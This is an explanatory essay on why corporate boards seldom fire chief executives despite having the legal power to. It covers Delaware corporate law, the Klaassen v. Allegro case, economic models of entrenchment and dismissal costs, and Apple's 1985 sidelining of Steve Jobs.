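# Boards' power to dismiss executives, and its limits when a leader seems indispensable

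## The legal power to dismiss and the words used for it

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. It reinstated him within five days.

Most company boards have the power to dismiss executives, and a simple majority of directors can usually do so at a single meeting. This legal power settles less than one might expect. Some dismissals last, but others are reversed within days, or stand while staff and clients leave. Many are never put to a vote because the directors believe the company cannot do without the executive.

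### Who can remove whom

Shareholders (American statutes call them stockholders) own a corporation but do not run it. They elect directors, who form a board that supervises the business and makes its largest decisions. Directors act as a body, so a single director has a vote but no right to give orders. The board appoints the officers, who run the company from day to day, and the chief executive is the most senior officer. The chairman presides over the board. A founder may well be a shareholder, director, chairman and chief executive at once, and can lose one of these positions while keeping the others.

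An American company can choose which state's corporate law governs its internal affairs, wherever its offices are. Two-thirds of publicly traded US companies, and more than 60% of the Fortune 500, have chosen Delaware, according to Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law*.

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the business or directs those who do, unless the certificate of incorporation (the founding document, or charter) assigns the task to someone else. A majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of five, three directors can hold a valid meeting and two of them can carry a motion, unless the charter or the bylaws (the company's internal rules) require more.

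Officers come under section 142. They serve for the term set by the bylaws or the board, until a successor takes over or they resign or are removed earlier. The section does not require cause for removal or give officers a right to a hearing, and bylaws commonly let the board remove any officer at any time. Under section 141(k), the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director with or without cause, but fellow directors cannot. A chief executive dismissed by the board may therefore remain a director and keep a vote on the board. Shareholders normally need cause to remove a director if the board is "classified", meaning that only some of its seats come up for election each year. Where one class of shares elects a director, only that class can remove that director without cause.

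Directors and shareholders can act without meeting by written consent, a signed document that records the decision. The Delaware Code requires every director to sign, so a board cannot use this route against a chief executive who is also a director and refuses to sign. Unless the charter forbids it, shareholders need signatures only from holders of enough votes to carry the motion at a meeting, so someone with a majority of the votes can change the board within hours.

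An employment contract changes what a dismissal costs the company but usually doesn't limit the board's power to dismiss. It may provide for severance pay or the early release of shares, and it often lists the kinds of misconduct that free the company from paying. If the board dismisses an executive without one of those grounds, the company owes the money. Courts will normally order the company to pay rather than reinstate the executive.

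Chief executives are often shareholders themselves, and some hold controlling votes, which are shares or classes of shares that let one person elect and remove the directors. Founders frequently obtain them by keeping a class of stock that carries several votes per share. The directors can still dismiss a chief executive who holds controlling votes, but the chief executive can then replace them with directors who will reverse the decision. This is why investors at Uber in 2017 and WeWork in 2019 had to bargain with founders whom an ordinary board could have voted out.

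Even a majority stockholder, however, has to go through the board. In Gorman v. Salamone, a dispute over control of Westech Capital, the majority stockholder tried to use a bylaw that let stockholders remove officers directly. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, invalidated the bylaw. As *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) explains, choosing officers is a core function of the board, and a stockholder who wants a different chief executive must first elect directors who will appoint one.

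A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Delaware's rules for nonprofits replace stockholders with "members" and let the charter set up a governing body quite different from the standard one. In many nonprofits the directors are the only members, so they elect and remove one another, and no owner can replace the board. OpenAI's board in 2023 was of this kind, so no owner could remove the directors or support them.

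### Klaassen v. Allegro

Nearly all of these rules applied at Allegro Development, a Dallas company that sells software for energy trading. Eldon Klaassen founded it in 1984 and owned almost all of it until 2007, when two investment funds agreed to invest $40 million, most of which went to Klaassen for some of his shares. He kept a majority of the shareholder votes. The new board had five members: Klaassen, a representative of each fund, and two outsiders whom Klaassen had proposed and the funds had approved. Neither Klaassen nor the funds had a majority on the board without support from the outsiders.

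The company then did badly. It had forecast $85 million in revenue for 2010 and took in less than $35 million. Laster (2013), in the Court of Chancery's trial judgment, *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation*, traced how the outsiders gradually lost patience. In July 2012 one of them, Raymond Hood, warned Klaassen that the funds' two directors needed only one more vote to remove him. Klaassen went straight to the company's general counsel, who told him that he had no employment contract and that the board could remove him. An outside law firm confirmed this.

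By October the other four directors had decided to replace Klaassen. They kept the plan from him because, as one of them testified, they did not want an angry chief executive with access to the code, the cash and the employees. Hood sent Klaassen a false explanation of why the general counsel needed to attend the regular board meeting on 1 November. Towards the end of that meeting the four asked Klaassen to step outside, called him back, and voted to replace him with Hood, with Klaassen abstaining.

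Seven months later Klaassen sued, claiming that he was still chief executive. At trial he argued that the funds' directors had acted disloyally by firing him to force him to buy out their shares, and that they had given Hood the job in exchange for his vote. Laster held that Klaassen had lost the right to complain, so he did not rule on these arguments. In *Klaassen v. Allegro Development*, an opinion by Jacobs (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result and addressed the complaints of lack of notice and deception.

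The complaint about notice failed outright. Directors have no right to advance notice of a regular meeting, so they have no right to know beforehand what colleagues will raise there. The four had conferred several times without Klaassen before the meeting, and he called these conversations special meetings held in breach of the bylaws. Jacobs answered that they had only talked and prepared, and that the board acted when it voted on 1 November, with Klaassen in the room.

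The claim of deception was harder to reject, and it depended on whether the board's decision was void or merely voidable. A void act has no legal effect from the start, and nothing the injured person does later can make it valid. A voidable act stands until someone with a right to object persuades a court to set it aside, and that person can forfeit the right by his own conduct. Delaware treats an act as void if it is beyond the corporation's powers, fraudulent, or a gift or waste of its assets. Klaassen's dismissal was none of these. The board had the power to remove him, and he complained that it had used that power unfairly. The decision was therefore at most voidable, because his claim was in equity, the branch of law that restrains the unfair use of legal rights and also takes the claimant's behaviour into account.

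Klaassen lost because of how he behaved after the vote. Under the doctrine of acquiescence, a person who knows the facts and his rights loses his claim if he stays inactive for a considerable time, freely does something that amounts to recognising the act he is challenging, or behaves so that the other side believes he has approved it. His private intentions are irrelevant. Klaassen had helped Hood settle in, negotiated a consulting agreement under which he would report to the chief executive, and announced that he would hold Hood to account for the company's results. He had also signed a written consent taking Hood off the audit committee because Hood, as chief executive, was an employee and could not sit on it, which made it hard to argue that Hood did not hold the post.

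Jacobs expressly declined to approve of deception and left open whether the false email would have undone the dismissal if Klaassen had objected at once. In a later case about QLess, a maker of queue-management software, the Delaware Supreme Court (2021) upheld a finding of affirmative deception, but held that the lower court had not created any duty of notice for regular meetings. Special meetings, which companies call outside the regular schedule, are riskier because directors must have notice of them. In *Terminating the CEO*, a memo on the case, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb reads the opinion as strongly implying that the notice must list the agenda, though the court did not need to decide the point. A board that wants its decision to survive a lawsuit does best to vote at a regular meeting and avoid deception beforehand.

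Klaassen's voting majority did not save him either. On the day he sued, he delivered a written consent removing Hood and the other outsider, George Patrich Simpkins, from the board and naming three new directors. Laster upheld Simpkins's removal and one of the appointments but rejected the rest. In 2007 Klaassen had promised to vote his shares so that the chief executive would always have a board seat and two more seats would go to outsiders chosen by the chief executive and approved by the funds. The promise protected whoever was chief executive, and Hood had since replaced Klaassen in that job.

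### Formal and real authority

The legal power Allegro's directors used is formal authority, which is the right to decide, in this case to appoint and dismiss an executive. Real authority is effective control over what happens, whoever holds that right. The distinction comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which lists a board and its management first among its examples.

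In their model a principal (the board) and an agent (the chief executive) have several possible projects in front of them and cannot at first tell good from bad. Each can spend effort finding out. The board learns the truth with probability *E* and the chief executive with probability *e*. A board that knows picks its own favourite, worth *B*. A board that does not know accepts the chief executive's proposal, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. The proposal is worth *αB* to the board on average, where *α*, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, measures how far the two sides' interests agree. With *g(E)* for the cost of the board's own investigation, its expected payoff is

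*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g(E)*

Suppose, for illustration, that the board is informed 20% of the time and the chief executive 90% of the time. The board then makes its own choice in 20% of cases and accepts the chief executive's in 72%. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough to act. The board keeps full formal authority throughout, but the chief executive holds most of the real authority, and the board is sensible to allow this. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate's share of real authority grows when the superior is overloaded, when decisions are urgent, and when several superiors share the benefit of stepping in. These conditions describe a part-time board fairly well.

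The model is about choosing projects, but it extends easily to dismissal, because directors get much of what they know about a chief executive's performance from the chief executive. At Allegro, Klaassen's updates in the last weeks of a quarter would lead the directors to expect good results, and the bad news came after the quarter had closed. Real authority can also come from the loyalty of staff or clients, as well as from information.

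Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss inside a firm can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top and delegation can always be withdrawn. Aghion and Tirole, by contrast, allow a superior to give up a decision permanently. For Baker and colleagues, delegation lasts because both sides value their future dealings enough to keep an understanding that no court would enforce. On this view, a board can always take back the powers it has delegated to a chief executive, though doing so breaks that understanding. The argument does not apply to rights outside the chain of command, such as a founder's votes or a seat guaranteed by a shareholder agreement, which a board cannot revoke.

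Dismissal means ending an executive's employment or office against his or her wishes, including through a resignation that the board has demanded. Indispensability is the value an organisation would lose if the best available successor replaced a leader. Perceived indispensability is the loss that the board, staff or investors expect, rightly or wrongly. Entrenchment is protection from dismissal that comes from something other than the value a leader adds for the owners, such as voting power or a board of friends.

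Allegro's directors agreed by late August 2012 that Klaassen had to go, but they could not proceed because they had nobody to replace him. They lacked succession readiness, which means having a named successor who is able and willing to take over at once and will defend the decision. Hood at first did not want the job, and his change of mind convinced one of the funds' directors that dismissal was the best course. Years earlier, the funds had tried partial curtailment, which removes some of a leader's powers but keeps the leader in the organisation. They had insisted on a chief operating officer to handle daily business, but he resigned after ten months because he could not work with Klaassen.

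In a negotiated exit, the leader agrees to the terms of departure, such as money, title, votes and timing. How hard a leader bargains depends on his or her outside option, which is the best position available elsewhere. Employees who might follow the leader out have outside options too. In a reversal, a dismissed leader regains the same post, or control, because of pressure after the dismissal. Klaassen tried unsuccessfully to get a reversal in court, while Altman returned without a lawsuit.

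## Why boards that can dismiss a chief executive seldom do

Boards of large American companies dismiss about 2% of their chief executives in an average year. Some of the rest are doing well, and a few hold enough votes to protect themselves, but most could be dismissed at the next board meeting. Economists have tried to work out whether the low rate reflects good judgement or reluctance.

### Counting dismissals

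The 2% figure comes from Taylor's *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010). Companies seldom announce firings, so Taylor had to infer them. According to Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, he took departures between 1970 and 2006 from Forbes's annual list of executive pay and looked up the Wall Street Journal's coverage. He counted a departure as a firing if the board or the newspaper described it as one, or if it had no other explanation, such as death, illness or a job elsewhere.

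More recent counts are somewhat higher. Lyman, in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, found 1,260 forced exits in 42,513 firm-years (one company observed for one year) between 1994 and 2019, or about 3% a year. The risk peaks at roughly 4% early in a chief executive's tenure and then generally declines.

Counts of dismissals depend on how researchers read vague announcements. In *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021) sorted 4,141 departures by cause. They classed 870 as dismissals for job performance and 153 for personal conduct, together about a quarter of the total. When they compared their coding with three earlier datasets, the classification of dismissals differed in 10% to 25% of cases. Ray Irani, for example, stepped down as head of Occidental Petroleum at 75, after large investors had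 called for change, and stayed on as executive chairman. One dataset lists his departure as voluntary, but Gentry and colleagues think he negotiated the terms of a forced exit.

The newest figures, in exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), look far higher because they are shares of departures rather than of companies. This commercial research firm covers the Russell 3000, an index of the 3,000 largest publicly traded US companies. It scores each departure from 0 to 10 on signs of pressure such as short notice, short tenure, a missing explanation and a weak share price, and treats a score of 8 or more as forced. By this standard, 39.8% of the chief executives who left in 2025 were forced out. Forced exits peaked in 2024 at 134, about 4.5% of the companies in the index, and were lowest in 2017 at 48, or 1.6%. Because a weak share price raises the score, these data are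 a poor guide to whether weak performance causes dismissals.

In *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen (2021) do not classify departures as forced or voluntary. They assume that when a company does very well, its chief executive leaves only for unrelated reasons such as age, and they attribute any higher turnover at companies with worse results to performance. On this measure, 38% to 55% of departures would not have happened had performance been good, about twice the share that earlier studies classed as forced. The measure also counts executives who resigned because the company was in trouble, so it overstates the number of dismissals by boards. But it suggests that many executives whose departures were announced as retirements were pushed out, and that 2% is probably too low.

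### What Taylor's model infers from the low rate

A low dismissal rate could be right, because replacing a chief executive is expensive and a board that cannot observe ability directly may be wise to wait for more evidence. Taylor built a model to find out how much of the low rate these reasons could explain.

In the model, a board hires a chief executive without knowing how able he or she is, and begins by assuming average ability. Each year it sees the company's profits relative to those of its industry. It also receives what Taylor calls an additional signal, meaning everything else directors can observe, such as changes in market share or new projects that have yet to earn anything. The board then revises its estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence. In its simplest form the revision is

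new estimate = old estimate + *w* × (latest result − old estimate)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. It is small when profits are noisy and shrinks as evidence accumulates, so one bad year counts less against a veteran than against a newcomer.

The board then chooses between keeping the incumbent and paying to replace him or her with a newcomer of unknown ability. A newcomer is worth slightly more than the average newcomer's ability suggests, because the board can keep a good one for years and dismiss a bad one. Dismissal makes sense once the board's estimate of the incumbent's ability has fallen far enough to justify the cost. When the cost is higher, the estimate has to fall further, so boards dismiss fewer executives.

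Suppose a company has $10 billion in assets and its board expects the incumbent to earn one percentage point less on them each year than a typical newcomer would. That is $100 million a year, or $600 million over six more years, ignoring interest. The board should dismiss the incumbent if it puts the cost of replacement at $300 million, but not if it puts it at $1.3 billion.

Taylor used the dismissals that boards had made to estimate the cost that would explain them. He found that the average board behaves as if replacing the chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million.

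Some of this cost falls on the company, which pays severance and search fees. A new chief executive also often replaces senior managers and changes the strategy, which temporarily disrupts the business. These costs reduce profits, so Taylor could estimate them from company accounts. The rest falls on the directors, who face the time and stress of a change and may lose an ally or friend. They may also care more about working with someone they find comfortable than about shareholder value. Taylor calls this part entrenchment, and he inferred it by subtracting the cost that shows up in profits from the total cost boards appear to act on.

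Knowledge at Wharton gives a much larger total for the same research, $1.3 billion, made up of $300 million in real costs and $1 billion in entrenchment. The $200 million is a minimum for that total. Company size may explain much of the gap between the two. *How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?* (Remesal, 2018) reports Taylor's estimate as 6% of a company's assets, which is $200 million at a company with about $3.3 billion in assets and $1.3 billion at one with about $22 billion.

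The model predicts that if entrenchment disappeared and nothing else changed, boards would dismiss 13% of chief executives a year and shareholder value would see a one-time rise of 3%. Profitability would increase by only 0.5%. Bad chief executives would still do some damage before the board recognised them, and companies would pay the real cost of replacement more often. Boards already dismiss the worst performers, so most of the extra dismissals would involve people who were bad but not terrible.

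The 3% measures the harm to shareholders once a chief executive is in place. Taylor points out that shareholders might still accept some entrenchment before hiring one, for instance by appointing a friendly board to attract a talented candidate. If boards fired more readily, fewer people might want the job, and those who took it might avoid worthwhile risks. He also found almost no entrenchment in the larger half of the S&P 500, possibly because directors there have public reputations to protect.

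A dismissal rate of 13% would be extraordinarily high. *CEO Succession Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Tonello, 2024) put turnover for all reasons, including retirement, at 8% of S&P 500 companies in 2024. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025) projected total turnover of only 13% for 2025, an unusually busy year. Boards may be that timid, but the model may also omit some harm from dismissals that directors are right to fear.

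One possible explanation is that boards fear losing staff or clients. Taylor's estimate of the real cost reflects only changes of chief executive that took place. If a board keeps its chief executive because the best employees would leave too, the loss it avoids never appears in any company's profits, and the model treats the board's caution as entrenchment. Some of the $1 billion could therefore reflect boards' belief that their chief executives are indispensable, and in some cases that belief could be correct.

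### Later estimates

Remesal used a model to separate forced from voluntary departures instead of classifying them beforehand. He drew on the timing of departures, pay and cash flows for chief executives appointed between 1993 and 2013. He estimated that boards dismiss 1.2% of chief executives a year for poor performance and that a replacement costs 3.4% of assets, or $64 million at the median company. As a share of assets, that cost is about half of Taylor's estimate. Remesal attributes the difference to his data and methods, and suspects that classifying departures from news reports mislabels some of them.

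Remesal also looked at whether the cost depends on how independent the board is. Among big companies it was 4% higher where fewer directors were independent, as one would expect if friendship protects chief executives. Among small companies the relationship was reversed, which Remesal suggests is because they lack suitable replacements. Nickerson (2013), in *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, likewise found that the difficulty of matching companies with the right managers has a considerable hidden cost. A board that looks entrenched may simply have nobody to appoint, as was the case at Allegro in the autumn of 2012.

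Lee (2014), in *Board Dynamics*, comes closer to Taylor. He modelled boards that choose their own members and decide whether to fire the chief executive, and estimated that the personal cost of a firing to directors can be as large as $116 million on average. When a chief executive of average ability has strong ties to the board, raising the share of independent directors from half to all of them reduces that cost only from $189 million to $159 million. Lee's explanation is that directors who count as independent may still have personal connections with the chief executive.

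Lyman also concludes that boards fire chief executives too rarely and that board independence makes little difference. He estimates that boards learn slowly about a chief executive's ability, with about 40% of their initial uncertainty remaining after 15 years. Entrenchment raises pay, because a chief executive with little fear of dismissal needs more performance pay to stay motivated. Lyman estimates that average pay would fall by 9.1% without entrenchment.

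These studies agree more on the direction of the effect than on its size. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Lee and Lyman both built on Taylor's framework and treat reluctance to fire as a private cost to directors. Independent evidence does show that boards judge ability imperfectly. Jenter and Lewellen found that boards learn about ability more slowly than Bayesian models predict. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan examined 875 forced and 2,490 voluntary departures between 1993 and 2009. They found that boards are more likely to fire a chief executive after the whole industry has done badly, although a board that can separate skill from luck should ignore a downturn that hits every competitor. Boards may therefore keep weak chief executives in good times and dismiss able ones in bad times, a pattern hidden by a low overall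 dismissal rate.

### How chief executives make themselves harder to remove

A chief executive can also make their own dismissal more expensive for the company through the investments they choose. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, describe manager-specific investments, which are worth more under the manager who chose them than under anyone else, perhaps because they depend on that manager's expertise or relationships. Replacing the manager would lose some of that value, so managers have a reason to favour these investments even when others would serve the owners better.

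Suppose a company can choose between two projects. One is worth 10 whoever runs the company, and the other is worth 8 under the present chief executive but 2 under any successor. The owners would prefer the first, but a chief executive worried about dismissal would prefer the second, because it adds 6 to the cost of a change while reducing the company's value by only 2. Once the money is spent, the board is right to count that 6 as a cost of dismissal, because the chief executive has become harder to replace, although the owners would have been better off had the company never made the investment.

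Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) argue in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* that a chief executive's success can weaken the board's oversight. A new chief executive has little bargaining power, because the board could hire someone else who looks just as promising. After several good years, the board rates the incumbent above any likely replacement, and the chief executive can use the threat of leaving to obtain higher pay and a less independent board. Such directors supervise less closely, and if results later deteriorate, they must decide whether to dismiss a chief executive to whom they partly owe their seats.

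*CEO-Board Dynamics*, by Graham, Kim and Leary, used data from 1920 to 2011 to show this pattern within individual companies, where researchers had struggled for years to find it. Board independence rises when a new chief executive arrives and falls as his or her tenure lengthens, and it falls faster after good performance. Long-serving chief executives are also more likely to become chairman. Lee's estimates suggest that ability explains less than half of the variation in board independence. Directors do not always stay loyal to the chief executive who proposed them. Klaassen had proposed both outsiders on Allegro's board, and both voted to remove him.

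### A decision the board may face twice

A simple test brings these costs together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published model. Let *S* be the company's value under the successor and *I* its value under the incumbent. *K* is the direct cost of the change, such as severance and search fees. *L* is the loss if staff or clients follow the departing leader, and *p* is the chance that they do. A board acting for the owners should dismiss if

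*S* − *I* > *K* + *pL*

Suppose *S* is 105, *I* is 100, *K* is 1, *L* is 40 and *p* is 5%. The successor would add 5 and the expected cost is 1 + 0.05 × 40 = 3, so the board should dismiss the chief executive. The same is true for any *p* below 10%.

Entrenchment can change that answer. If the directors also feel a personal cost equivalent to 3, they compare a gain of 5 with a total cost of 6 and keep the incumbent, although the owners would have gained 2 from a dismissal. A manager-specific investment instead reduces the gain from replacement. Suppose both company values include the project worth 10 under anyone. If the chief executive had chosen the other project, *I* would be 98 and *S* would be 97, and even a board with no personal reluctance would keep the incumbent.

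Now suppose that the board does dismiss, and the announcement raises *p* from 5% to 50%. Employees discover how many colleagues are angry, clients start calling, and competitors make offers. The company has already spent *K*, so it no longer affects the choice. With the successor in place, the company is worth 105 − 0.5 × 40 = 85. If reinstating the old chief executive would keep everyone, the company is worth 100 less whatever the reversal costs, including any payment to the successor and the damage to the board's authority. Reversal therefore pays whenever it costs less than

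*pL* − (*S* − *I*) = 20 − 5 = 15

The board can still consider the successor the better manager, with *S* and *I* unchanged. But it made its first decision alone, using its own estimate of what others would do. By the time it decides again, employees, clients and competitors have acted, and their actions determine *p*. Employees who realise that the board would now do better to reverse its decision have a further reason to threaten to leave, since they will not have to carry out the threat if the board gives in.

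A board that had expected *p* to reach 50% would not have dismissed the chief executive, because the expected cost would have been 21 and the gain only 5. Dismissing a chief executive and then reversing the decision is worse than doing nothing, because the company incurs both *K* and the cost of the reversal and ends up with the same chief executive. The board should therefore base its first decision on the value *p* will have after the announcement. Directors who keep their plans secret, as Allegro's did, cannot ask the staff what that value will be.

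## Apple, 1985: a founder loses his division and leaves

A board that fears the reaction to dismissing an executive can try reducing the executive's authority instead. Apple's directors did this to Steve Jobs, the company's co-founder, in the spring of 1985. By September he had resigned and was starting another computer company with five Apple employees.

John Sculley was Apple's chief executive in 1985, although people often say that Apple fired Jobs from that post. Sculley had come from Pepsi-Cola in 1983 after Jobs courted him for months. Jobs was chairman and general manager of the Macintosh division. The directors took the division from him but left him as chairman, and he resigned that post once newspapers began to report that the board might remove him.

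### April: a decision without a date

Jobs's division launched the Macintosh in 1984 and sold some 250,000 that year, but demand then fell sharply. Uttal (1985) reported in *Behind the Fall of Steve Jobs* that the division missed its Christmas sales target of 150,000 by about 50,000 and averaged only 19,000 sales a month in early 1985. It was also months late with a large disk drive that business customers needed. Most of Apple's profit came from the older Apple II, whose marketing staff Jobs had once addressed as the "dull and boring product division".

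In *John Sculley* (Greelish, 2012), Sculley says he and Jobs fell out because Jobs wanted to cut the Macintosh's price, keep advertising it heavily and give the Apple II less attention. Sculley thought Apple could not afford both the price cut and the advertising, and that it needed the Apple II to deliver the sales and profits its shareholders expected.

The dispute was hard to settle because Sculley was Jobs's boss, but Jobs chaired the board that could dismiss Sculley. When the directors met on 10 and 11 April and urged Sculley to assert himself, he answered, by Uttal's account, that it was hard to act as chief executive when one of his division heads was also the chairman. Mac History's *Showdown at Apple* quotes him telling the directors that they could back him in asking Jobs to step down or find a new chief executive.

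Accounts differ on whether the directors pushed Sculley to act or he pushed them. Uttal writes that directors had been pressing a reluctant Sculley since December. According to *Showdown in Silicon Valley*, by Gelman, Rogers and colleagues (1985), Sculley decided that Jobs was hurting the company and persuaded the board to act. Sculley, speaking 26 years later, remembered taking the dispute over prices to the directors. They asked Mike Markkula, Apple's vice-chairman and third co-founder, to spend about ten days interviewing executives, and then followed his advice. Uttal mentions no such inquiry.

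The sources also disagree about what the board decided. Uttal reports a resolution that Jobs would give up the Macintosh post, but gives no date. Andy Hertzfeld, one of the Macintosh's designers, recalls that the board told Sculley to strip Jobs of all authority and that Sculley held off, hoping Jobs would consent. According to Low End Mac, a website whose history of the episode draws on several biographies, the board left Jobs in charge on condition that results improve. Cain writes in *Behind the Boardroom Coup That Forced Steve Jobs Into Exile*, a note on his 2026 book, that Jobs lost the chairmanship in April. That cannot be right, because he was still chairman in September.

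The decision may have been vague. A person close to both men told Uttal that Sculley saw it as a phase-out and Jobs saw it as a reprieve. Jobs kept the division, the chairmanship and his access to the directors for another seven weeks, and he used them to try to reverse the decision.

### May: the attempt to remove Sculley

Jobs and Sculley had agreed on a likely successor, Jean-Louis Gassée, who ran Apple France. Gassée was to join the Macintosh division as marketing director and later take charge of it, but he wanted the date of his promotion in writing. The demand outraged Jobs, who also seems to have begun to wonder what he would have left if a reorganisation abolished the division. He asked his closest aides whether they would choose him over Sculley if they had to. Uttal reports that they said yes, with more reluctance than enthusiasm.

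Jobs planned to win over the directors while Sculley was in China. According to Low End Mac, Jobs told Gassée, who passed the news to Apple's chief lawyer at a barbecue. Sculley cancelled his trip and confronted Jobs in front of the executive committee on the morning of 24 May. The committee spent three hours trying to find a future role for Jobs and failed.

That afternoon Jobs told his own managers, in tears, that he was resigning, but they talked him out of it. Over the holiday weekend he asked Sculley for some kind of operating job and gave a dinner at which his supporters tried to win over Markkula. According to Low End Mac, Sculley telephoned the directors one by one, and all of them backed him. On 28 May Sculley told Jobs that he would have no operating role.

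Three days later, Apple announced a new structure that replaced its product divisions with departments for functions such as manufacturing and marketing, which eliminated the job Jobs had fought to keep. Sculley had been working towards this structure since 1983.

### Why the board prevailed

Jobs was Apple's largest shareholder, but he had too few votes to change the board. Uttal puts his stake at 11.3%. Low End Mac says 14%, which does not fit the share counts published that year. Jobs arranged during the summer to sell 1.35 million shares and keep 5.5 million, according to Rogers (1985), in *Steve Job's Silent Summer*. Apple had 61.8 million shares outstanding, a figure that Gray and Miller (1985) give in *Apple Chairman Jobs Resigns, Citing Firm's 'Hostile' Response to New Venture*. His stake was therefore

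(1.35 + 5.5) ÷ 61.8 = 11.1% before the sale

5.5 ÷ 61.8 = 8.9% after it

To replace the directors, Jobs would have needed the support of shareholders holding roughly another 39% of the company, and Markkula, who held 9%, sided with Sculley.

That left Jobs to persuade the directors, and he had little to offer them. They preferred their current chief executive, Sculley, who had said he would leave if they did not support him. Jobs had no obvious candidate except himself, and Sculley later recalled that the board had been unwilling to give Jobs the post before recruiting Sculley from Pepsi. Apple did have replacements ready for Jobs's own duties, whereas Allegro's directors had to wait two months until a successor was ready. Del Yocam, who had run the Apple II division, took over engineering, manufacturing and distribution, with Gassée under him in charge of product development.

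It is less clear how firmly the other executives supported Sculley. Uttal reports that Yocam and the head of sales, Bill Campbell, felt unable to speak up for either man. In Low End Mac's version, Sculley demanded that each executive choose between him and Jobs, and the head of human resources replied that both men should go. Neither account mentions anyone outside the Macintosh division backing Jobs, who needed support more than Sculley did.

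Jobs and Sculley knew the most about the business, and they wanted opposite things. If Sculley remembers Markkula's inquiry correctly, Markkula questioned the managers under them, and the directors no longer had to guess which of the two to believe. In Aghion and Tirole's model, that would be an increase in *E*, the chance that the board is itself informed.

### A chairman with nothing to do

Apple said in June that Jobs would take on "a more global role in new product innovations", but he had almost no work. According to Low End Mac, his only official duty was to chair five board meetings a year. In *Jobs Talks About His Rise and Fall* (Lubenow, 1985), he said that Apple gave him two weeks to leave his office and moved him across the street to a building he nicknamed Siberia. Most management reports stopped reaching him. He rang the senior executives to offer his help, and none called back.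 In July Sculley told financial analysts that Jobs had no role in running the company and would not have one in the future.

Sculley says he repeatedly tried to interest Jobs in research projects, but Jobs insisted on an operating position. Jobs says he received no assignments. Both may be partly right. Jobs did ask for an operating job in May, and Sculley had little reason to give one to a man who had just tried to depose him.

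By late August Jobs was planning a company to make computers for universities. He told the board about it on 12 September, and the directors liked the idea enough to suggest that Apple might buy 10% of the company. Sculley asked him to stay on the board. The next morning Jobs gave Sculley the names of five employees who were leaving with him.

Jobs and the directors then quarreled over what he had promised the day before. Jobs says he told them that he would take some people, though not enough to disrupt the company. Sculley says they understood him to mean a few junior staff. Markkula said publicly that Jobs had implied he would recruit no key personnel. The five included the manager of marketing to universities, a financial controller and engineers who knew about important research, and the directors concluded that Jobs had deceived them.

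Jobs delivered his resignation letter to Markkula's house on the night of Tuesday 17 September. Cult of Mac's *Today in Apple history* gives the date as the 16th, and Low End Mac gives it as the 13th. But in the letter, which Low End Mac reprints, Jobs refers to a conversation "on Friday" and to newspapers from the morning he wrote it, so he cannot have written it on Friday the 13th.

### The lawsuit

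Apple sued on 23 September, accusing Jobs of breaching his duties as chairman by secretly planning a company and recruiting for it, as Pollack (1985) reported in *Apple Sues Ex-Chief Over Computer Venture*. It also claimed that he meant to exploit confidential work that Rich Page, one of the five, had done on a new computer. Apple asked for more than $5 million in damages and for limits on the use of its information, but did not ask the court to stop the new company from forming.

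Apple and Jobs settled in January 1986. Jobs's company, Next, agreed to sell no computer before July 1987 and to hire no more Apple employees for six months. *Steven Jobs Settles Suit Filed by Apple* (Pollack, 1986) reported that Next's machines also had to be more powerful than Apple's and run different system software. Apple won the right to inspect the prototype, but only for 30 days. Trade-secret specialists regarded this limit as a coup for Jobs, according to *Apple Computer and Jobs Reach Pact Barring Sale of New Machine* (Gray, 1986). Jobs had not expected to sell anything before late 1987, after the sales ban ended.

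The departures harmed Apple less than the directors' anger might suggest. One longtime executive told Gelman and colleagues that replacing the five would delay plans by two to three months. Jobs's admirers did not leave en masse, and Apple's shares rose on news of his departure. By January, Next employed about ten former Apple people. *L*, the loss if others follow a leader out, turned out to be small. By contrast, the chairman whom Saatchi & Saatchi removed a decade later took major clients with him.

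### What a narrower role keeps and what it risks

A company that keeps a leader in a smaller job retains his knowledge and reputation and avoids a public break. It can also restore his powers later if the board has misjudged him. Apple got some benefit from this arrangement. In the weeks after Jobs lost the division, he promoted the Macintosh at French universities and travelled to the Soviet Union to look for business. But a resentful insider has free time and daily contact with the people he might want to hire.

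Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the smaller job includes real work. Suppose, using invented numbers, a better manager for the founder's division is worth 10 to the company, the founder's other work is worth 4, and the company loses 20 if he leaves and colleagues follow.

| What the board does | Gain from the new manager | Founder's other work lost | Expected loss from departures | Net gain |
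|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses him outright | 10 | 4 | 20% × 20 = 4 | 2 |
| Gives him a smaller job with real work | 10 | 0 | 5% × 20 = 1 | 9 |
| Leaves him a title without work | 10 | 4 | 30% × 20 = 6 | 0 |

Leaving the founder with a title but no work ranks worst here because the company loses his contribution anyway, and he is still in the building, where he can recruit its employees. This ranking assumes that he recruits more successfully from inside than he would from outside, which is plausible but can't be established from Apple's case alone.

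Apple had a chance of a better outcome in April, because Jobs had hinted to colleagues that he might like to run a research operation. Low End Mac reports that Sculley's plan of 20 May put Jobs in a new laboratory called AppleLabs. But nobody had set a date for Jobs to hand over his division, so he spent those weeks fighting for it. After he tried to remove Sculley, the two men no longer seem to have trusted each other enough for the arrangement to work.

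Keeping Jobs as chairman was also awkward, because he still formally outranked the man who had taken away his division. The duties and the rank belonged to different people, as they did at Allegro during its chief operating officer's short tenure.

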